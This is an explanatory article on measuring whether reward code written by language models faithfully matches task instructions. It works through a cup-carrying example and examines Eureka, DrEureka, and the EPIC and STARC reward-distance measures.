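# Measuring how faithfully language models translate task instructions into reward code

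## What it means for reward code to match an instruction

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent may control a robot arm, a car in a video game or a walking machine in a simulator. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and a piece of code called the reward function returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward. Usually nothing else in the set-up specifies the task, so the agent learns whatever behavior the code rewards.

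People have mostly written reward functions by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% reported using trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Since 2023, many research groups have used large language models to write reward functions instead. The designer describes the task in a sentence, the model turns the sentence into code, and an agent trains on that code. A rising reward curve is very weak evidence that the code matches the sentence, because the agent's total reward climbs whether or not it does. Faithfulness is the degree to which a reward function ranks the behaviour the designer intends above behaviour the designer does not intend.

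### Runs, returns and a cup of water

A policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions. Letting a policy run once and recording what happens gives a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the total reward along it. Many set-ups count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

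With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum.

Most reward functions add up several terms, each multiplied by a weight. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), for example, the language model GPT-4 writes reward code for simulated robots. For a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation, one version of the code adds 0.5 times a term for correct rotation and 0.3 times a term for keeping the fingertips near the object, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The weights determine which of these goals the hand's behavior favors when they conflict.

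A smaller, invented case is easier to work through by hand. A household robot 2 metres from a table is told to "carry the full cup to the table without spilling". Suppose the model writes code that gives 1 per metre of progress towards the table, −0.1 per step to discourage delay, and +10 on arrival, with no discounting. Here are four runs.

| Run | What happens | Progress | Steps | Arrival | Return |
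|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | careful, arrives with a full cup | +2 | 40 steps, −4 | +10 | 8 |
| B | fast, spills, arrives | +2 | 15 steps, −1.5 | +10 | 10.5 |
| C | careful, stops short | +1 | 40 steps, −4 | 0 | −3 |
| D | fast, spills, stops short | +1.5 | 15 steps, −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The return ranks the runs B, A, D, C. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) defines the preferred trajectory, among those with the same starting point, as the one with the higher return, so any reward function, together with a discount factor, gives a ranking. In the designer's own ranking, run A obviously comes first, but ordering the rest takes some judgement. If this designer minds a wet floor more than an unfinished errand, since somebody else can carry a full cup the last metre, the order is A, C, B, D. The paper's trajectory alignment coefficient expresses the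 agreement between two such rankings as one number.

### Three mistakes in the cup code

The code as written omits a requirement, since none of its terms depends on the water. The only difference between runs A and B that affects the reward is the number of steps, so B scores higher than A for any step penalty above zero. Changing the weights can't fix this, so the code needs a new term that depends on the water.

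Suppose the model adds a spill penalty of 2. The term is now present and has the right sign, but its weight is wrong. B still outscores A, 8.5 to 8, because B takes 25 fewer steps, which is worth 2.5. Any penalty above 2.5 ranks A first, but matching the designer's whole order takes a penalty above 13.5, because B has to score below C's −3. How much the lower places matter depends on the robot. With a penalty of 5, a robot that can manage run A will settle on it, but a clumsier robot that can only choose between spilling and stopping short will spill.

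The remaining mistake is harder to catch. Suppose the code subtracts 15 whenever `water_height` is lower at the end of the run than at the start. The model has assumed that `water_height` is the depth of water in the cup, but in this simulator it is the height of the water's surface above the floor. The cup starts on a kitchen counter, which is higher than the table, and in the two unfinished runs the robot stops with the cup held well above both. The code therefore penalizes A and B, where the robot put the cup on the table, but not D, where it spilled the water.

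| Run | Original code | Spill penalty 2 | Spill penalty 15 | Penalty 15, wrong variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | −7 |
| B | 10.5 | 8.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| D | 0 | −2 | −15 | 0 |

The code in the last column raises no errors, but it ranks the designer's favourite run last. A reader who skims the code will see a spill penalty with a sensible name and a large weight.

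### From intent to behaviour

These mistakes all occur when the instruction is translated into code, which is one of three steps. The designer puts part of their intent into an instruction, the language model turns the instruction into code, and training turns the code into behaviour. Part of the intent can be lost at each step.

An instruction never states everything its writer wants. The designer of the cup robot also wants it not to knock over a chair on the way, but didn't think to write that down. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Its evidence comes from software repairs collected from GitHub, where the real purpose of a repair may depend on offline discussions or old project conventions that the written task only partly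 records. Other goals are clear to people but hard to define precisely, such as winning races while keeping good sportsmanship, an example from *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025).

The August 2026 review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* calls the gap between instruction and code the grounding gap. In a simulator, "keep the object stable" could mean little change in orientation, a steady contact force, little visible motion or some mixture, and the model has to pick. The usual errors, according to the review, are using variables that do not exist in the environment, misreading an axis direction and mistaking a local measurement for a global one. Language models also tend to get the direction of a term right (distance should shrink, safety margins should grow) but its size wrong. A helper term a hundred times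 larger than the task reward in effect replaces the task.

The Qwen Team roughly measured how much harder it is to check whether reward code matches an instruction than whether the instruction is clear. The team built a model-based judge to check both on tasks where automatic tests serve as the reward code. Across five versions of the judge, its F1 score against human labels, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was between 91 and 95 for clarity and between 75 and 81 for the match. Judging the match requires working out both what the instruction means and what the code covers. These results cover one judge and one kind of task, and reward code for robots may be easier or harder to read.

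Rewards written by hand can also fail to match the task. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience a small grid world in which the agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, yet 53% of the participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. One gave +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers otherwise. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) had judged how good each situation was on its own, but the agent maximises total reward over time. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but with them in opposite corners only 14 were, so a check in the easier layout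 alone would have passed 11 faulty rewards.

The behaviour that reward code produces also depends on training, which may fail to find the behaviour that the code ranks highest. Booth and colleagues trained agents on the same reward function with two standard algorithms. The agents reached an average score of 232,055 on the true task with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Training can also find behaviour that the designer did not foresee, in which the code gives a high reward for the wrong thing. This is usually called reward hacking.

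### Two formal statements of the problem

Researchers who automate reward writing need to say exactly what they are searching for, and most of them have settled on a version of the "reward design problem", which goes back to work by Singh, Lewis and Barto from around 2009. *Eureka* adapts it to code. Write R for a reward function, 𝒜(R) for the policy that training produces from it, and F for a fitness function, a human-written task metric that gives any policy a score. The aim is to find

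R* = the reward function for which F(𝒜(R)) is largest.

In this statement, the language model receives the instruction as a string of text, but the score F depends only on the policy. If the designer changed the instruction from "without spilling" to "as fast as you can" and left F alone, the same reward function would still count as the best answer. For the cup, F might be 1 if the cup reaches the table and 0 if not. Runs A and B would then tie, and the search would not favor code that prevents spilling.

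*MLREF* (2026), a paper on building reward functions from reusable modules, still states its problem in the policy-only form. So does *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), though there F may come from the user or be "determined automatically". The Gran Turismo paper also uses this form but assumes that F is unavailable during the search, because a metric can be as hard to define as a reward or take too many resources to evaluate.

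Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, change the score itself. Their function S takes two inputs, the policy and the instruction I, and measures how well the policy's behaviour fits the instruction. With L for the training procedure and E for the environment, the aim becomes

R* = the reward function for which S(L(E, R), I) is largest.

They do this because a policy can pass the success test and still ignore the instruction, like a simulated humanoid that throws a package it was supposed to push. In the cup example, S can now distinguish A from B because the score takes "without spilling" into account. However, something has to compare a recorded run with a sentence, and that comparison is far less clear-cut than checking whether the cup is on the table.

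Neither statement mentions intent directly. In the policy-only form, F reflects intent only as far as the person who writes it thinks of everything that matters. In the instruction-conditioned form, S reflects only the intent expressed in the instruction. A robot that carries the cup without spilling but crushes the chair on its way should get full marks from S, because the instruction doesn't mention the chair. In principle, F could be the designer's own judgement, and the Gran Turismo paper allows for cases where F is implicit in the user's mind, but a program cannot query a person's judgement thousands of times. The same paper adds that users refine their idea of the best agent by watching agents, so the target changes during the search.

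Both statements also score the policy rather than the reward function. Suppose a short training run with the original cup code produces a slow, careful robot that does A every time. That robot gets the top score on both F and S. But the code still gives B 2.5 points more than A, so a longer training run or a quicker robot may well lead to a policy that does B. The ranking view of Muslimani and colleagues applies to the reward function itself. They define reward alignment as the extent to which a reward function preserves human preferences, and checking whether it ranks B above A requires no training.

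### Why a useful reward can be an unfaithful one

A faithful reward for the cup would be easy to write. It would give 1 if the cup stands full on the table at the end and 0 otherwise, so run A would get 1 and the other three runs 0. Designers avoid such sparse rewards because an untrained robot may go through thousands of runs without ever getting the 1, which leaves it nothing to learn from. The progress term rewards the robot for moving towards the table from the first step, long before it can carry anything there.

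That help can come without changing the best behaviour. Many different reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour, and Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, ask which of them an agent learns from fastest. In their small test worlds, agents learned faster from a penalty for every step than from a reward at the goal. Learning speed is therefore separate from correctness, and it is not very stable. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did on the true task after training, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was never higher than 0.12.

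For one family of helper terms there is a proof that they do no harm. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, its potential, to every state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Now add up these extras over an endless run, with discounting. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its last part cancels the first part of the step before. The cancelling goes on down the line until only −Φ(s₀) is left. If all runs begin in the same state, every return shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can make a worse policy come out as the best one, unless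 one assumes more about the environment. Muslimani and colleagues extended the result from the best policy to the entire ranking. Their proof covers runs without an end, and it requires that the things compared share the same distribution of starting states.

The cup's progress term has this form, with Φ equal to minus the distance to the table and γ = 1. However, the runs stop, so the conditions of the proof do not hold. Over a run, the term adds up to the final potential minus the initial one, which is 2 for A and B, 1 for C and 1.5 for D. The term could therefore change how unfinished runs rank against finished ones, but here it doesn't. Without it, the returns for A, B, C and D are 6, 8.5, −4 and −1.5, and the order is still B, A, D, C.

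B still ranks highest, because shaping preserves the ranking set by the rest of the reward, even when that ranking is wrong. The progress term is excellent for teaching a robot to cross a kitchen. The cup code also looks fine during most of training, because a robot that improves from D to A has improved by both the code's standard and the designer's. The two standards disagree only when the robot is good enough to choose between arriving carefully and arriving fast.

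### Five kinds of validity

The August 2026 review, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, warns against equating a better policy return with a correct reward. It sorts the evidence for a reward into five levels, which it uses to organise other people's results. It runs no experiments on the levels, so they are useful for the distinctions they draw.

Format validity means that the surrounding system can parse the code, which requires correct syntax and variable names and data types that exist. Execution validity means that the code also runs safely on real states. A cup reward that divided by the distance to the table would parse, but it would divide by zero when the cup reached the table. The review also includes the handling of final states and of numbers too large for the machine under execution validity.

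Reward code is semantically valid if the reward rises and falls with real progress on the task. One can test this without training anything, by checking that successful runs outscore failed ones or by changing one relevant fact and holding the rest fixed. For the cup, one such test removes half the water from a recorded state and calls the reward function again. The original code fails because it returns the same reward as before. The version that misreads `water_height` passes, because removing water from a stationary cup lowers the surface and the penalty responds correctly. Semantic tests catch only the errors that their cases cover, and this version's error appears only when a test lowers a full cup.

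Reward code has behavioural validity if an agent trained hard on it still does what the instruction asks. According to the review, a good correlation between reward and task metric on recorded data cannot replace testing the trained agent, because training changes which states the agent visits and steers it towards those with high reward. Loops, stalling and unsafe shortcuts may appear only after this training.

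Structural assurance covers properties that hold by construction: a proof that a helper term is potential-based, a fixed upper bound on the reward, or a reward machine, which is a small diagram of task stages and the permitted moves between them. The review treats the five kinds of evidence as complementary, and strong evidence of one kind implies nothing about the others. A high compile rate, for example, is evidence only about format and execution. A cup reward could come with a proof that its progress term is harmless and a guarantee that no single step earns more than 11, and still make the robot run across the kitchen and spill the water.

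## Eureka: scoring by task success and against expert-written rewards

Ma and colleagues released Eureka in October 2023. It put the policy-only problem statement into practice as a search over reward functions written by GPT-4. They trained a policy on each generated reward function, scored the policy with a human-written task metric, and compared the score with that of a policy trained on an expert-written reward.

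### One round of the search

The language model receives the task text, often a single sentence such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and part of the simulator's source code. A script cuts the code down to the lines that compute the agent's observations, so the prompt shows which variables exist but includes no existing reward code. The prompt also gives some general advice and asks for the value of each reward term alongside the total.

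The model writes 16 reward functions from these inputs, each independently of the others. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka trains one policy on each working function with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and computes the task metric F for each policy. It then selects the function whose policy has the highest F as the best of the round.

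The model then gets the winning code back with a summary of the training run, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The summary lists values of F and of every reward term from successive stages of training, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The prompt also contains instructions to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training, and to shrink any term that is much larger than the others. The model writes 16 new functions, and the search continues for five rounds.

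In one humanoid run, the second-round reward was the sum of a term for forward speed and a term for torso height. During training the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 then flattened both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and the best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The per-term numbers matter for the search, because when Ma and colleagues returned only F to the model, the average score on nine tasks dropped by 28.6%. But these numbers describe how well training optimises each term, and training can optimise a term well even if it measures the wrong thing.

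Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per task, generating up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidate reward functions, and reported the best of the five runs.

### Who wrote the metrics and the expert rewards

The 29 tasks come from two public benchmarks for the IsaacGym simulator. Nine come from the simulator's own benchmark and include balancing a pole, hovering a quadcopter and opening a cabinet. The other 20 come from a benchmark called Bidexterous Manipulation, in which a pair of robot hands does tasks such as stacking blocks or opening a bottle. Both benchmarks include task metrics and expert rewards. Ma and colleagues say the active researchers who designed the tasks wrote these rewards. They also used the benchmarks' official task descriptions wherever possible.

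Neither GPT-4 nor the Eureka team wrote the standard used to judge Eureka's rewards, which counts in favour of the evaluation. The training settings favoured the expert-written rewards, because the benchmark designers had tuned PPO to work well with them.

For the nine IsaacGym tasks, F has a different unit each time (steps survived, distance gained), so Ma and colleagues convert it to a human-normalised score:

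score = (F of the method − F of sparse) / |F of the expert − F of sparse|

Here "sparse" is a policy trained with the metric itself as its reward. Suppose the sparse policy gets 2, the expert's 6 and Eureka's 8. Eureka's score is then 6/4 = 1.5, where 1 means matching the expert. If the expert had got only 2.5, the same Eureka policy would score 6/0.5 = 12. A small gap between expert and sparse can therefore produce a very large score, and one Eureka reward scored 11.98 on the cabinet task. When the expert reward does worse than the sparse one, a policy that exactly matches the expert scores −1 rather than 1. For the 20 two-handed tasks, the main comparison uses plain success rates.

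### The 83% and the 52%

According to the abstract, Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% includes ties. In the body of the paper, Ma and colleagues report that Eureka did better than or on par with the expert on all 9 IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 of 29 in total.

Eureka clips each task's score to between 0 and 3 before computing its 52% average improvement over expert-written rewards, because several outliers would otherwise dominate the average. If improvement means the average score minus 1, each task at the cap adds about 7 percentage points, so seven or eight such tasks could produce the whole gain even if the rest only matched the expert-written rewards. Clipping was cautious, but the average is still a poor guide to performance on a typical task.

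Eureka's advantage over the expert rewards looks solid. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, and they report a statistically significant lead across the 100 resulting runs on the two-handed tasks. Eureka also beat an earlier system, Language to Rewards, in which the model fills in a template of ready-made terms, even though Ma and colleagues built many of those terms from the expert rewards. The rewards GPT-4 wrote in 2023 were clearly useful for getting a high F.

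### The metric that picks the winner also marks it

Whether the generated rewards were faithful depends first on how much of the intent the task metric F captures. For pole balancing, F is the time the pole stays up, which captures nearly all of the intent. Other metrics leave out a lot of it.

| Task | What the task text asks for | What F counts | What F ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | run as fast as possible | distance gained | the gait |
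| Kettle | hold kettle and bucket, pour the water into the bucket | kettle spout within 0.05 of the bucket | the grip, the tilt, the water |
| GraspAndPlace | pick up an object and put it into a bucket | object within 0.2 of the bucket | whether it is inside |

On the kettle task, the expert reward reached a success rate of 0.11. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka the expert's code to start from, one round of revision raised this to 0.91. Both versions reward the hands for being near the two handles and the spout for being near the bucket, and neither has a term for pouring. The success rate measures how reliably the spout reaches the bucket, not whether any water leaves the kettle.

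One of the door tasks is stranger. The official description of DoorOpenInward asks for "a opened door to be closed", but success requires a variable called `door_handle_dist` to be above 0.5. If this is the gap between the handles of a double door, as the name suggests, then success means an open door. A reward that followed the sentence would score zero, and the search would discard it in favour of one that disobeyed. (The printed metric for a sister task runs the other way, so the list may contain a misprint.)

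Another difficulty is that Eureka uses the task metric F both to guide the search and to grade the result. F chooses the winner of every round, and its values go back to the model as feedback. The five fresh training runs guard against a reward that won through one lucky run, but not against a blind spot in F, because a policy that exploits the blind spot will do so again in all five. A search through hundreds of candidates should produce a high F whether or not the rewards are faithful. An independent test would need a measure that the search never used.

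Comparing generated rewards with expert-written ones doesn't separately measure faithfulness, since the comparison also uses F, the task success metric. It may even penalise experts for being careful. An expert who wants a robot to run smoothly gives up some speed, and if F counts only speed, a generated reward can score higher by leaving smoothness out.

### Comparing the code itself

Ma and colleagues compared the generated and expert rewards directly on the nine IsaacGym tasks. For every step recorded while a policy trained on a Eureka reward, they computed both rewards, then calculated the Pearson correlation between them. Most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the expert's and still scored higher on F. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks, and in a few cases it was negative. The researchers present this as evidence that Eureka's rewards are novel, and suggest that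 human rewards for hard tasks are further from optimal, which leaves more room for improvement.

A weak correlation between the generated and expert-written rewards is hard to interpret as evidence for or against faithfulness. Potential-based shaping changes the reward at each step, and therefore the correlation, without changing which behaviour is optimal. Formal distances such as EPIC and STARC try to ignore such differences. The recorded steps also cover only the states visited in one training run.

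Ma and colleagues print one reward, for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation, that has a correlation of −0.26 with the expert reward and a normalised score of 1.45. The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers. Multiplying two quaternions entry by entry and adding the products gives a number q. Because each orientation has two quaternions with opposite signs, q is 1 or −1 when the orientations match, and it is 0 when they are half a turn apart. GPT-4's code treats q as a distance and gives a reward of exp(−0.5m), where m is the smaller of q and 1 − q.

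| Object relative to target | q | m | Rotation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120° off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 180° off | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120° off | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.28 |
| matches | −1 | −1 | 1.65 |

The reward rises steadily as the object turns towards the target when q is negative, but when q is positive, an object half a turn away from the target earns as much as one in the right position. The fingertip term has a similar mistake. The code sets the distance of any fingertip beyond a threshold to zero, which earns the full amount, and a flat penalty of 0.5 only partly offsets this. The policy still beat the expert's on F, perhaps because the reward guided training well enough when q was negative. A reward can therefore score higher than an expert's on the metric even if its main term uses its main variable incorrectly. Calling the function on one state that matches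 the target and one that is half a turn off would have revealed the orientation mistake before training.

In another example, PushBlock, the text describes two hands and two blocks, and the expert reward measures each block against its own goal. The generated reward never refers to a second block. It uses a single object position, which it rewards for being close to the left goal and also for being close to the right goal. Ma and colleagues print the two functions to show how much cleaner the generated one is than the expert's, which contains leftover commented-out code. The generated function is cleaner, and its clear layout makes the missing block easy to spot.

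### Human feedback on the humanoid's gait

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F "may not fully align with human intent", and they ran one experiment that did not use F in the search. A person watched the trained humanoid and typed a comment in everyday language to replace the automatic statistics. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16.

The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. The person asked for running, so GPT-4 added a reward term for alternating the legs, and the next policy waddled like a duck with its torso near the ground. After the person commented on the low torso, the third policy hopped on one foot. GPT-4 wrote the fourth reward function to discourage hopping but dropped the penalty for a low torso, which it restored in the fifth when the person asked. A metric based on distance would penalize these gaits only if they were slow, since they all move the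 humanoid forward.

They then showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had taken no part in the research. One showed the humanoid trained with human comments, the other the best humanoid from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the first, although it ran a bit slower and F would have ranked it lower. This is the only place in the Eureka evaluation that uses a measure from outside the search to judge a result. The test was small, with one pair of policies, one task and a question about overall preference.

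The students judged only the videos, and the code behind the winning video has faults. It contains a penalty with the comment "both feet off the ground", which uses entries 54 and 55 of the observation list. In the observation code that GPT-4 received, those entries hold joint forces, and the force sensor readings start at entry 75. The code also sums the penalty over all the robots in the simulator and subtracts the same total from each, so it does almost nothing to stop any one of them from jumping. The humanoid still ran acceptably, probably because of the other reward terms.

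### DrEureka: the same method on real robots

Testing on a real robot is another kind of outside check. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used Eureka to train a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to run at 2 m/s. They trained the policy in simulation, then ran it on the robot on a 5-metre track in the lab.

They expected the selection step to cause problems. In simulation, a robot can often raise its score by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that maximises the score tends to favour rewards without safety terms. To counter this, they changed the instruction. The plain prompt specified only a forward velocity of exactly 2.0 m/s. The longer one added that the policy would run on a real robot and should therefore be steady, with the torso level and at a height of 0.34, the legs moving smoothly and the joints away from their limits.

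Given the plain prompt, GPT-4 wrote a reward that summed a speed term, a penalty for abrupt changes of action and a penalty for rotating the body. The prompt had not asked for either penalty, and nothing in the reward depended on height, tilt or joint limits. Given the longer prompt, it wrote a reward that multiplied factors for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. A robot running at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 10 cm too low gets only 61% of that reward, and one that pushes any joint past its limit gets nothing for that step.

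| Reward and training conditions | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, no safety text, fixed physics | 1.83 | 0.0 |
| Generated, safety text, fixed physics | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Generated, safety text, expert's varied physics | not reported | 1.35 |
| Generated, safety text, GPT-4's varied physics, average of 16 | not reported | 1.66 |
| Expert's reward, expert's varied physics | not reported | 1.32 |

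The first two rows differ only in the safety text and the resulting reward. The reward generated without the safety text produced the faster robot in simulation, but that robot did not walk at all in the lab. A search that selected rewards by simulated speed would have picked it. GPT-4 translated the short sentence reasonably well, but the designers also wanted something that neither the sentence nor the metric included. The paper includes only one final reward function for each prompt, however, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the wording rather than chance in the generation.

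The other rows involve domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physics (friction, mass, motor strength and so on) during training so that the policy copes when the real world differs from the simulator. GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of ranges, and Ma and colleagues tested the policies from all 16 on the robot. The best reached 1.83 m/s, but they picked it using the same test that measured its speed, so the average of 1.66 is the fairer figure. The expert set-up reached 1.32, but it differed in both the reward and the physics ranges. With the expert's ranges for both rewards, the generated reward got 1.35 and the expert's 1.32, which is no real difference given the spread between runs. Most of the advantage over the expert therefore seems to come from the choice of physics ranges. Ma and colleagues put little weight on the ordering and more on the generated set-up working on a real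 robot.

In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as it could. The expert policy rotated the cube 3.24 radians, the average generated policy 4.67 and the best 9.39. (The paper's introduction gives the best policy "nearly 300% more" rotations than the expert's, but 9.39 is nearly three times 3.24, or about 190% more.) But the expert policy held the cube for the full 20 seconds, while the average generated policy dropped it after 16.29 seconds, a difference that total rotation alone doesn't show.

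The last task, balancing on a yoga ball, had no expert reward for comparison. The robot stayed up for 15.4 seconds on average in the lab, and for more than four minutes outdoors with appropriate limits on its speed. That is good evidence that the reward was useful, and the task's goal is fairly plain. However, the prompt included a suggested scale for any penalty on motor torque, so the instruction already contained some expert knowledge.

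Later systems mostly use Eureka as a baseline. *RF-Agent* (2026) reran it with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at the original 16 samples per round. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) compared its own method, which receives video, with an adapted Eureka that receives text summaries. Lee and colleagues found that Eureka matched their own system's success on humanoid tasks but followed the instruction less well. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for the physical world, most later work uses Eureka's loop of writing, training and revising.

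## EPIC and STARC: measuring the distance to a reference reward

When a generated reward correlates weakly with an expert's, as most of Eureka's did, the two functions may reward different behaviour, or they may reward the same behaviour with different numbers. Multiplying every reward by ten or applying potential-based shaping, for example, changes the numbers but not the best policy. Two reward functions can also be almost equal everywhere and still rank all policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward function multiplied by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number.

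*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that ignores scale and shaping. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) revises EPIC. Both were intended for rewards learned from human data, but they work on any function that computes a reward from a state, an action and the next state, including one written by a language model. Both measure how far such a function is from a reference reward without training an agent on either.

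### Nine moves between three places

Suppose a robot can be at the counter, in the doorway or at the table. At each step it either moves to one of the other two places or stays where it is, so there are nine possible moves. The reference reward R is 1 for every step that ends at the table and 0 for the others, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Shaping R with a potential Φ that is 4 at the counter and 0 elsewhere adds 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step.

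| Move | Reference R | Shaped R′ | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| counter to counter | 0 | −2 | −1/3 |
| counter to doorway | 0 | −4 | −1/3 |
| counter to table | 1 | −3 | 2/3 |
| doorway or table to counter | 0 | 2 | −1/3 |
| doorway or table to doorway | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| doorway or table to table | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Over the nine moves, the correlation between R and R′ is exactly 0. The shaped code gives a reward of 2 for going back to the counter and only 1 for reaching the table, so someone reading it would probably reject it. But leaving the counter gives a reward of −3 or lower. Under R′, a robot that goes from the doorway to the table and stays there collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and one that makes a detour to the counter collects 2 − 1.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. Both runs collect the same totals under R.

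EPIC removes the shaping by rewriting each reward function in a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are drawn independently from a distribution over states, A is drawn from a distribution over actions, and E is the average over these draws. The formula takes the reward for the move, adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant that centres the result. If shaping raises the potential of s′ by 1, the reward for moving into s′ rises by γ. The average reward for leaving s′ falls by 1, and the formula multiplies it by γ, so the two changes cancel.

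With uniform distributions, the average shaped reward is −3 for leaving the counter and 1 for leaving each of the other places, and the overall average is −1/3. The canonical value of the move from counter to table is therefore −3 + 0.5 × 1 − (−3) − 0.5 × (−1/3) = 2/3. For the reference reward, these averages are all 1/3, so the canonical value is 1 + 1/6 − 1/3 − 1/6 = 2/3 again. The last column shows that the canonical values of the two functions are equal for every move.

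EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The canonical step reduces the distance between R and R′ from 0.71 to 0. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

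Gleave and colleagues checked this on an agent that moves along a line towards the origin. They estimated an EPIC distance below 0.001 between a sparse reward and its shaped version, which are equivalent. Correlating episode returns, a more obvious way to compare rewards, gave a distance of 0.56 for the same pair. This happened because the episodes began in different states, and shaping shifts the return by an amount that depends on the starting state.

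### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Regret is the return an agent loses, as scored by the reference reward R_A, when it follows the best policy for another reward R_B instead of the best policy for R_A. Writing G for the return under R_A and D for the EPIC distance, the theorem by Gleave and colleagues is

G(π_A) − G(π_B) ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where π_A and π_B are the two best policies and ‖R_A‖ is the root mean square of the reference reward. K measures coverage. At every time step, and for both policies, the probability of each transition must be at most K times its probability in the sample. If the sample leaves out something that one of the policies does, no finite K exists and the guarantee is gone. The theorem also assumes discounted runs without an end and finitely many states and actions, though a version for continuous spaces replaces K with a smoothness condition.

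The bound holds for any starting position and any physics, provided the coverage condition is met, but it is loose. In the three-place example, K is 9 if the sample spreads evenly over the nine moves. Since ‖R‖ is about 0.58, the right-hand side is then about 166 times the distance. No policy there can lose more than 2, so the bound is useful only when the distance is below about 0.012.

The EPIC formula ignores the environment's physics, so it can distinguish rewards that a training run would not. Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions for a small grid, one of which has a cliff with a penalty of 4. If every step goes where the agent intends, both rewards lead to the same best route, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. On a slippery floor, the best policy for the cliff reward detours along the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to stay clear of the edge, while the best policy for the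 other reward does not. Similarly, a slow robot's careful behaviour hides that the original cup code gives a higher reward to a fast robot that spills.

A large EPIC distance, however, does not imply a large regret. If the environment moves the agent to a random place whatever it does, every policy earns the same return, so even opposite rewards cause no regret.

### A reward that differs in one place

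The choice of transitions matters most when a reward is right nearly everywhere. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a maze where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They wrote a reward called Mirage that equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent trained on Mirage ended with a true return of −30.4, against −5.19 for one trained on the true reward.

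| Source of the sampled transitions | EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward |
|---|---|
| expert policy | 0.00005 |
| random actions | 0.017 |
| mixture of the two | 0.397 |

The expert's runs never went near the mirage, and the distance computed from them was no bigger than the sampling error from comparing the true reward with itself. Random actions rarely reached the mirage either. The mixture of the two did, because the expert's actions took the agent around the wall and the random actions made it stray from the path. For rewards learned by ordinary methods, the distance was much more stable, varying by less than a factor of two between the three samples. Policies trained on the rewards with small distances did well even in a second maze with the wall in a different position.

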